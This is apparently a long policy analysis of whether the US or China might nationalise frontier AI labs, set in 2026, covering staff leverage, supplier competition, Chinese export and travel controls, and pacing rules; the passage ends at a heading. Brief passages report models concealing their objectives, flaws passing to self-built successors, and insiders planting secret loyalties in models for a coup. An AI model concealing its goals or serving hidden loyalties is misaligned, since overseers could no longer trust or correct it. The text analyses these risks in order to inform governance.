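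Anthropic says in its filing that its models "increasingly perform our research". But people still supply most of the important ideas and judgement, so the researchers a government would most need are the ones AI would replace last. Their leverage could weaken well before they are replaced, because a government that had to keep 50 people instead of 2,000 could offer each of them a great deal of money and influence, although each resignation would also do more damage.

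### A choice of suppliers

If one lab refuses a request, the government can go to another. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026) and would no longer depend on a single provider. The switch had taken less than four months, and it solved most of the military's problem without the government taking over Anthropic.

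Suppliers are not perfect substitutes. Up to a third of the work had not yet moved, and the National Security Agency was reportedly still using Mythos. But the leading models are close enough in ability that, according to jhallard, the labs overtake one another within weeks. A government that seized one lab would soon have an outdated model unless it could keep that lab running at full speed.

Competition does less to protect the labs from nationalisation when officials are worried about danger instead of supply. Having four suppliers helps a general who needs a model for logistics, but it means an official who fears that AI research is getting out of control has four companies to watch. Aschenbrenner wanted to merge the labs partly for this reason.

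The government could also end competition between the labs by accident. jhallard describes how it might favour a cooperative lab with contracts and resources until its rivals gave up. The favoured lab would then face less pressure to improve, and the government would have nobody else to buy from.

The same thing could happen without any favouritism if research accelerated. If a lab's software doubles in efficiency every six months, a competitor four months behind has software about 63% as efficient. If it doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the competitor's software only a quarter as efficient. One company might then pull so far ahead that the government could no longer turn to the others. The government would also have no alternative if every lab refused the same request.

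### Access without ownership

Contracts, classified work and informal pressure already give the government much of what it would gain by owning the labs. The Cairo Review expects the labs to become something like the arms industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. There are early signs of this. xAI, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate their models, although the department soon took down the page announcing this. By the summer, several AI executives reportedly believed that officials expected early access to new models and regular consultation before major launches.

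This access costs the government very little. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company took in about $35 billion in the year to September, so the government was paying it less than $350 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 6,000 years to spend what Anthropic was worth in early December. The Pentagon's ban presumably lowered the figure, but even ten times as much would be a tiny fraction of the price of buying the company.

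A contract also gives the government new models, which a seized copy of the weights does not. jhallard estimates that such a copy would fall behind the best commercial models within three months and perhaps, within a year, behind what skilled hobbyists could run at home. To keep up, the government would have to seize another copy every few months from a company with good reason to hide its best work.

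The drawback of being such a small customer is that the government has little commercial influence. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon without losing much direct income. jhallard describes how a dispute might then escalate. Officials first ask for an existing model without its contractual limits. They get it, but a few months later they want the newest version, and they discover that the model refuses some tasks because of how the lab trained it. So they demand a different model. A contract can satisfy the first two requests, which are about access. The demand for a different model is about what the lab trains, and officials who kept making such demands would be directing its research.

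Access to the labs' models is no longer a substitute for owning the labs when the government wants something that no lab will sell, such as a model trained for a use the labs forbid, or authority over the models that labs keep for their own research. The arrangements of 2026 barely cover those internal models.

### Permits, power and chips

A lab that relies on officials for its next data centre has a reason to make concessions before regulators act. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres would need, bring new power generation online and use less electricity at peak demand. Four months later, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through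 2045* describes both steps.

Federal help is also becoming more valuable to the labs. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres had "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic also depends on American diplomacy and trade policy, because its most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan.

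Officials can also influence a lab through its suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide Anthropic with computing power, but they also invest in it, sell its models and build competing ones. Anthropic warned that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. After Amazon's warning about Fable in June, The Cairo Review suggested that cloud companies might become unofficial regulators of frontier AI. These companies have large businesses to protect in Washington, so they may be quicker to cooperate with officials than a lab would be.

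Most of these forms of pressure work slowly. According to jhallard, officials who wanted to punish a lab could delay its chip deliveries, move it down the queue for a grid connection or write tariff rules that favoured a competitor's equipment. New chips take months or years to arrive, so withholding them would do little to stop a project already under way, but moving existing computing capacity from one lab to another might take weeks. Such pressure can hold a lab back, but it does not easily improve a cooperative competitor.

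OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits the idea that labs give way early, but Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand does not. Anthropic needed federal goodwill as much as anyone. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions affecting its staff. The company still kept its ban on the two military uses. A lab may therefore resist when it cares more about the demand than about the help it could lose, and officials would then have to drop the demand or force the lab to comply.

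### Political resistance

Many American officials, particularly Republicans, dislike state ownership on principle. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters that a government with shares in AI companies would focus on its returns and neglect the public interest. The public seems much less worried. In a survey reported in July, 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

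People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a September poll, commissioned by an advocate of public ownership, in which many more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. People often approve of an idea in a survey without caring enough to vote on it, but a politician who proposed a takeover would not obviously lose support. A draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review takes as an early sign of contingency planning.

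Wide share ownership might give more voters a financial reason to oppose nationalisation. Index funds, which hold many Americans' retirement savings, were likely to buy roughly $19 billion of Anthropic's stock in its IPO, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. That is little more than 1% of the company, so few savers would notice a loss, though their holdings will probably grow as insiders sell. Alphabet already has far more shareholders, which gives Google DeepMind more of this protection. But savers would have little to complain about if the government paid the full market price, so their influence is more likely to prevent a takeover below that price than one at it.

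Lobbying has had mixed results. Companies and their allies won a shorter review period in Trump's June order, but Anthropic's engineers could not get the export controls lifted immediately. Weakening a draft seems easier than stopping an official who believes there is an emergency.

Slow lawmaking is a stronger obstacle, because the government would probably need a new statute to take over the labs. That obstacle would be much weaker if both parties blamed the labs for a disaster, since Congress can act quickly, as it did when it passed the unpopular bank rescue of 2008.

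### No single alarming moment

When AI improves in small steps, officials can respond to each step with a small measure. They did this in 2026 after Mythos, the reported Fable jailbreak and the break-ins by AI agents, and each response relieved some of the pressure to do more. If concern builds over several years, officials will probably try most of the milder measures before they consider taking over the labs, and the results will influence whether they go further.

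Anthropic itself thinks progress might not stay gradual. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that if models build their own successors, new ones could appear too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. A flaw in one model could pass to the next and be hard to detect. Nolan adds that because newer models are better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they behave.

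Progress can also seem gradual to a lab's staff but sudden to everyone else. Suppose a company's best internal model is normally one generation ahead of its public one, and the gap grows to three generations. Employees would see three ordinary improvements, but officials who learned about them all at once would see an enormous jump. Controls on release can widen this gap, since a lab can keep improving its models while it waits for approval. Officials have so far avoided such a shock because progress has been gradual, but they might cause one by delaying releases.

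### Which factors would survive a crisis

The table ranks the seven factors by how well they would hold up if China stole the weights of a leading model, or if someone used such a model in an attack that killed thousands of people.

| Factor, strongest first | During such a crisis | As AI does more of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can leave | Holds, because a seized lab would still need them | Weakens most |
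| Permits, power and chips | Holds, because labs would need official help even more | Strengthens |
| Access without ownership | Holds unless the danger comes from research inside a lab | Weakens |
| A choice of suppliers | Holds if officials blame only one lab | Weakens if one lab pulls ahead |
| Private capital | Deters officials much less | Uncertain |
| Political resistance | Mostly fails | Little direct effect |
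| No single alarming moment | Fails immediately | Weakens |

Staff are the first obstacle to nationalisation because they could resign. If officials want a dangerous lab to stop its research, they can ban the work without taking over the company. They gain from directing the lab themselves only if they want the research to continue, and then they need people who know how to do it. The threat of resignations therefore deters officials most in the only case where nationalisation would be useful to them.

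Capital ranks low among the things that keep the labs private because a frightened Congress can find the money to buy them. At its early December price, buying Anthropic would cost 6% or 7% of national income, less than Congress approved within weeks in spring 2020. A financial crisis would change the order, because private capital would fail first. Staff would also have less to lose by leaving once their shares had collapsed. Some labs would close or merge, leaving the government with fewer suppliers.

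The factors that keep the labs in private hands depend closely on one another. Researchers can leave a seized lab more easily if a competitor has chips for them to use, and competitors survive only while investors pay for those chips. If the government seized every American lab at once, researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to go abroad. The Pentagon can get better terms from one lab because it can switch to another. Slow lawmaking protects the labs only while Congress has no reason to hurry.

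A single event could remove several of the seven obstacles to nationalisation at once, so they protect the labs less than seven independent obstacles would. A market crash could remove private capital and much of the competition. If officials discovered that a lab had secretly automated its research, they would conclude that their contracts and release controls had missed the most important development. The discovery would also cause alarm and give Congress a reason to act.

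### What automation would change

As AI takes over research, a lab's value shifts from its people to its model weights and chips. A government could seize those in a day, and the models would then do much of the work that departing staff had done. The models would not follow every government instruction, because they would still have the training their former owners gave them. Officials would need some people who could retrain them without damaging their abilities.

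Automated labs would also depend more on officials, who can grant or withhold the chips and electricity needed to run millions of AI researchers. A lab can't hide its data centres or move them quickly. This could make a takeover less necessary, because officials could negotiate from a strong position if they could cut off a lab's power or block its next shipment of chips. They would still have to know what was happening inside the lab to use that position well.

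jhallard's reasoning implies that a government that wants control should wait. If it acts while the labs still need hundreds of irreplaceable people, it may destroy what it wants to control. Once the labs no longer need those people, it can gain control by pressuring a few executives. jhallard doubts that politicians will wait, because their incentives favour acting at once. If progress is slow, human judgement would probably remain essential until 2030, and the staff's ability to leave would continue to protect the labs. If progress is fast, that protection could be gone within a year or two, at about the time when officials first had good reason to be frightened.

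## How China directs its AI companies without owning them

American labs' strongest protection is that their staff can leave, and this protection is weaker in China. In 2026 Beijing began requiring prominent AI staff at private companies to get permission before going abroad. It can also put pressure on companies in many other ways, most of which need no new law. Yet the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are private companies, and as far as outsiders can tell, their own managers decide what to train.

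### Permission to release and export

Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment that deals largely with content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Like Trump's June order, they therefore don't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

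On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to transfer a large model's weights or source code abroad if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is roughly a count of its weights
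- it ranks among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or a similar measure

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test gives officials wide discretion, because the draft doesn't name the organisation whose rankings count.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering their transfers immediately. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps, which the draft treats as a service rather than an export of technology. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China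 plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

### Party, capital, chips and people

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party cell wherever three or more members work together, and Chinese company law obliges firms to support it. A cell gives officials a source of information and a way to pass on requests without writing them down. The influence of these cells varies widely among private companies.

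The state also buys small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director can't outvote the other two but can tell officials what they are planning.

Computing power may be the more important tool, because Chinese labs have much less of it than American ones. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* notes that Beijing has encouraged them to use chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The Cairo Review reports that the agency in charge of the largest state-owned companies is pressing them to build computing centres and work with AI developers. The state-owned companies are also important customers for those developers. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, provides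 for the government to buy and lease computing services, evaluate models, and monitor and allocate computing capacity nationally. If a lab depends on that capacity, officials can support one project and deny computing capacity to another without ordering the lab's managers to do anything.

The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025, by contrast, reaffirms that private firms are an important part of China's "socialist market economy". The law is a weak legal barrier to a takeover, since the Communist Party, which would order the takeover, also controls the courts. But it shows that Beijing wants entrepreneurs to keep investing.

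China has tightened its control over AI companies' staff faster than its other controls on those companies. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms needed approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so the list could include a junior researcher. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by the autumn the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, and that new rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. Chinese researchers can still resign and join a domestic rival. But if the state took over every lab, staff who wanted to stay at the frontier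 could not easily go abroad, whereas Americans could.

### Manus and DeepSeek

Manus, which develops AI agents, tried to leave the Chinese system. A Chinese start-up founded it in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March the authorities stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase, although they had already completed it and Meta was using the technology in its products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The state blocked Meta's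 ownership without taking over Manus itself. The October draft would make such interventions routine, because it covers any transfer of control over Chinese AI technology to a foreign owner.

DeepSeek shows how the state treats a company that stays. In June 2026 it raised about 51 billion yuan, of which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion and the national AI investment fund 0.98 billion. Every outside investor except the national fund had to put its money into a partnership that Liang managed, and got no votes, as 郑 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). The state therefore got better terms than much larger investors, though it supplied less than 2% of the money.

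In September Anthropic accused DeepSeek of secretly passing its users' requests to Claude, in more than 12 million exchanges over two weeks in July. Some requests came from engineers working on a case-management system for a Chinese police force. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reported that China's internet regulator summoned the seven Chinese companies Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) reported that the regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff.

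DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October despite the investigation, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. State-linked investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied more than a fifth of the money, and they got no votes either. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that DeepSeek hardly negotiated its terms, and that some state investors stayed out because they disliked the structure. The partnership holding the new investors' money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so the state-linked investors' stake from this round is roughly 3.5%.

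Price is not what deters Beijing from taking over DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the October funding round at nearly $16 billion, which valued the company at a little over $90 billion. That is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's value in early December.

### Why Beijing might not want to seize a lab

The Cairo Review argues that a government with this much leverage has less reason to take a company over. According to the essay, Beijing could nationalise its labs, as Americans often assume, but would be worse off if it did. Chinese labs rely on talented young engineers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition between cities. A lab that answered to officials might lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing centres. By steering the labs, the state gets most of what it wants and the companies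 keep their incentive to innovate.

The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures. Events in 2026 came close to some of them.

| Condition | Nearest event in 2026 | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| A lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance | None known | None |
| A serious safety or political incident | Alleged leak of police and military data to Claude | Investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot |
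| War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten computing power | No acute crisis, though American chip controls continued | Encouragement to use domestic chips |
| American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Anthropic's Mythos | Talks with labs on limiting foreign access, then draft export controls |
| Loss of control over computing power, for example through foreign data centres or foreign capital | Meta's purchase of Manus | Order to undo the deal, and limits on American investment |

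According to the essay, the fourth condition is perhaps the most important. In its account, even if one of the five conditions arose, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, a stronger party presence, compulsory government access, control of computing power and direct instructions. It would formally nationalise a company only if those measures failed, or if the company became both central and unmanageable.

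The essay appeared around mid-June, so later events are a fair test of it. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to top models, and The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) connected the talks to worry about Mythos. These restrictions and the October draft that followed are the kind of measures the essay predicted, and Beijing did not take over any leading lab. DeepSeek's funding is even better evidence, because state investors accepted non-voting shares in the country's most prominent AI company when they could presumably have insisted on more.

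None of these events was a severe crisis, though, and the evidence from China is especially weak because officials can instruct a lab by telephone or through a party cell, leaving no public record. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, which will require it to disclose more about its owners but probably little about such instructions. If Beijing began deciding what a lab trained, which would count as nationalisation, outsiders might not learn of it for years.

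Automated research could also weaken the essay's main argument. Beijing holds back from nationalising its labs partly because it needs engineers who want to work hard for a private company. Once AI does most of the research, progress will depend more on computing power, which the Five-Year Plan already proposes to allocate nationally. Officials who decided how many chips each research project received would direct the research, whoever owned the company. China could thus gradually nationalise its labs without any single decision to do so.

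### Is Beijing already running a national project?

Observers disagree about how much the Chinese leadership wants AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised planning system. It points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. An article in The Wire China says China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, who differ over whether officials are committed to AGI, whether the labs think it is near and whether investors are funding it.

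The spending supports the sceptic's view. DeepSeek's October round set a Chinese record for AI, but it raised less than a sixth of what Anthropic expected from its share sales a month later. The national fund's contribution in June was worth about $150 million. If the government had believed the leading lab was about to decide the balance of power, it would probably have offered far more. These figures understate the total effort because the government also spends on chips and power stations, but they don't suggest a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

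### How each government reads the other

American agencies tend to link the companies' conduct to the Chinese state. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) accused six Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) states that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities.

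Knowing about the copying is much less than directing it. Within weeks China's regulator was questioning DeepSeek and Moonshot about sending sensitive data to an American company, which it is unlikely to have wanted. Beijing may have known about the copying but not about the data. Either way, the investigation suggests that the state did not fully control what the two companies did.

Chinese analysts draw a similar conclusion about the United States. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, they treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override military demands. They could also cite the former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board, President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect information from labs, and American executives' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons.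 The essay found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in their country's arms industry. On the public record of mid-2026, American labs had closer military ties than Chinese labs, even though Americans more often describe the Chinese labs as arms of the state.

Both readings are based on real facts but leave out the disputes between each government and its companies. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and judges disagreed about the case. Manus moved its headquarters abroad and later agreed to a sale that Beijing cancelled. A foreign intelligence analyst may see such disputes as minor compared with a government's power to win them.

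This kind of suspicion can escalate as each government reacts to the other. Suppose Washington demands early access to a model because it fears cyberattacks. Beijing sees a military connection and restricts its own labs, and Washington then takes the restrictions as a sign that Chinese models are military assets. Something similar happened in 2026. In July, Hsiao (2026) observed in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that limits on Chinese models would mirror Washington's recent moves. After the October draft, the trade expert Wendy Cutler told The National that the United States would respond sooner or later (*China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, 2026).

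### Whether suspicion leads to takeovers

So far the cycle has produced export controls, travel limits and investigations. Nationalisation would be a much larger step, and fear of a rival is also a reason to avoid it. A government that thinks it is losing a race wants its labs to work faster, and a takeover would probably slow them down for months. More money, more chips and stricter secrecy would all help sooner. American agencies took a similar approach in their advice on distillation, which asked the labs to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence.

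A full takeover of AI companies by one government would influence the other far more than partial controls do. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned in a March 2025 paper that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Such an attempt could also persuade Beijing that private firms were no longer enough. A Chinese takeover would give Americans who want a national project their strongest argument yet. A forecast that treats the two governments' decisions as independent will therefore underestimate the chance of both takeovers.

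In September 2026 the two governments set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Officials could reduce the risk of a mistake by using the line to ask about an alarming incident before reacting to it, though they would have little means of checking an answer about models inside a lab.

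Mutual suspicion probably raises the chance of nationalisation more in the United States than in China. If Beijing became convinced that Washington was building a secret weapon, it could order Chinese labs to cooperate, move computing power between them and stop their researchers from leaving the country, without taking ownership. American officials have no comparable power over research inside a lab. If they had the same fear about China, they would have to ask Congress for that power, and a frightened Congress might also authorise them to nationalise the labs.

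## Whether one state project would be safer than several private labs

If Congress debated taking over the labs, it would have to ask whether one state project would be safer than several competing companies. Officials who think so have a reason to support a takeover even if they don't fear China, and lab leaders who disagree have more than a commercial reason to resist one. Altman wrote in September 2026 that neither a single country nor a single lab should gain outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That January, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both men warned about private power, though both run companies that would lose their independence in a takeover.

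The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They consider it very unclear whether merging the Western labs would be good or bad, but tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Hastings-Woodhouse works out how to make a US government project as safe as possible, without taking a side on whether merging the labs would be good.

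In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or by one nation. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and later absorb the remaining projects. Belfield warns that building such institutions could take decades, so the partnership is unlikely to replace the labs by 2030.

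### Security of the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and the government's best protection. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that a merged project would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. If the project grew very large, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. They conclude that a merger would probably make the weights harder to steal, but would protect them more against weaker thieves than against China.

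Private labs have improved their security since then. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A total that high also means that Anthropic's systems had many weaknesses. A state project would probably be more secure, but a strict security rule for every lab would remove much of that advantage.

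### Pressure to race

With several labs, one careless company can endanger everyone. If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a powerful model, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer.

A single state project would also have no American rival to hurry it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

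This argument assumes that a merged project would carry the same 5% risk as each lab does now. If regulation cut each lab's risk to 1%, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 5% without a merger. Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

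The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might build a lead large enough to let it pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also cancel out the gain from the extra chips. Even with a comfortable lead, it would be politically hard to stop a project that Congress had created to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson think merging the American labs would probably intensify the race.

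Events in 2026 support the view that a state project would not be safer. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump, who would have been in charge of a state project that year, refused, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes this as a fearful industry facing fearless governments.

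### Concentration of power

Merging the labs would remove competitors that now have both the expertise to spot each other's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. It would also remove the pressure to sell good models cheaply, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. One project would work much more closely with the president than five companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

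Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a coup. Someone inside the project might train its models to have a secret loyalty, so that they would serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. With no rival labs, fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this.

Supporters of a merger can answer that one private lab might gain the same power by automating its research first. Hadshar and Davidson take that danger seriously but think regulation could contain it. For example, the government could limit how far ahead the leading lab gets by making it sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

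A state project could also be limited, for example to initial training and safety testing, with private companies then adapting and selling its models. But competing firms have to sell their models to survive, while a state monopoly would share its models only as long as its own rules required it. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. Of the four tests, this one favours several labs most clearly.

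### Scrutiny of models that stay inside

Officials running a state project could learn what a model can do before its release. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, so the leaders would have some warning before work had to stop.

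For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under her proposal, project staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to refuse to let the project train a new model. The board would also limit what AI systems doing research could do without people, and oversight would increase as these systems sped up the work.

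No private lab has to accept anything like this. But under a state project, people outside the government might see less than they do now. METR's report on Anthropic was made public, though with heavy redactions. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, and the November model scores well above the best one it has released, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The Trump administration, by contrast, has withheld even the seven-page framework it uses to review private models. Officials would therefore see more of the work under a state project, but anyone who might check on those officials would probably see less.

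Hadshar and Davidson think that choosing between one state project and several private labs matters less than doing either one well. Doing either well takes a competent government, and a government that can't find a permanent head for its AI testing centre would struggle to run a laboratory.

Some people support an early merger because they believe one will happen anyway as training becomes more expensive. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit.

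### Amodei's rules for private labs

Binding rules could give officials some of the advantages of a state project while leaving several labs in competition. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess the dangers before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. It would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
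2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. The regulator could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
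5. **Pacing.** Labs could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards had caught up. The regulator would set the levels.

Most of these rules would apply before a release, when the arrangements of 2026 are weakest. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily. It delayed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January, though smaller research projects continued, and it plans to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the company's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the delay.

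The usual objection is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so the article concludes that limits on American labs would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

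Other critics doubt that the rules would have much force. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of them but thinks a determined lab could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He adds that the labs, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to that comparison in September, arguing that bank examiners are effective only when the government can punish the bank.

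The power to block a model also depends on the level of harm that triggers it, and Ackerman criticised the level set in the bill Anthropic drafted. Representative Greg Casar rejects pacing altogether. He and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### What a waiting period would do

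Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The earlier example of the research loop gives a rough estimate of how much waiting would slow a lab. On the fast course, the lab's software doubles in efficiency ten times in 35 months. If each doubling needs a new model and the lab makes no progress while it waits, nine waits of 60 to 90 days would extend the 35 months to between 53 and 62. On the slow course, the same waits would add only 10% to 15% to a period of about 15 years. Nine waits of 14 days, the length Anthropic plans to try, would add about four months on either course.

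The real delay would be shorter, because the lab could keep working with its previous model. The rule would still have the most effect when research was moving fastest. On the fast course, the tenth doubling takes only 1.7 months, so even a 60-day wait would more than double that time. The wait would also give outsiders time for a review. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60.

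A lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which would count as "significant". The regulator would need a way to measure how much stronger each model was, and OpenAI has proposed one.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

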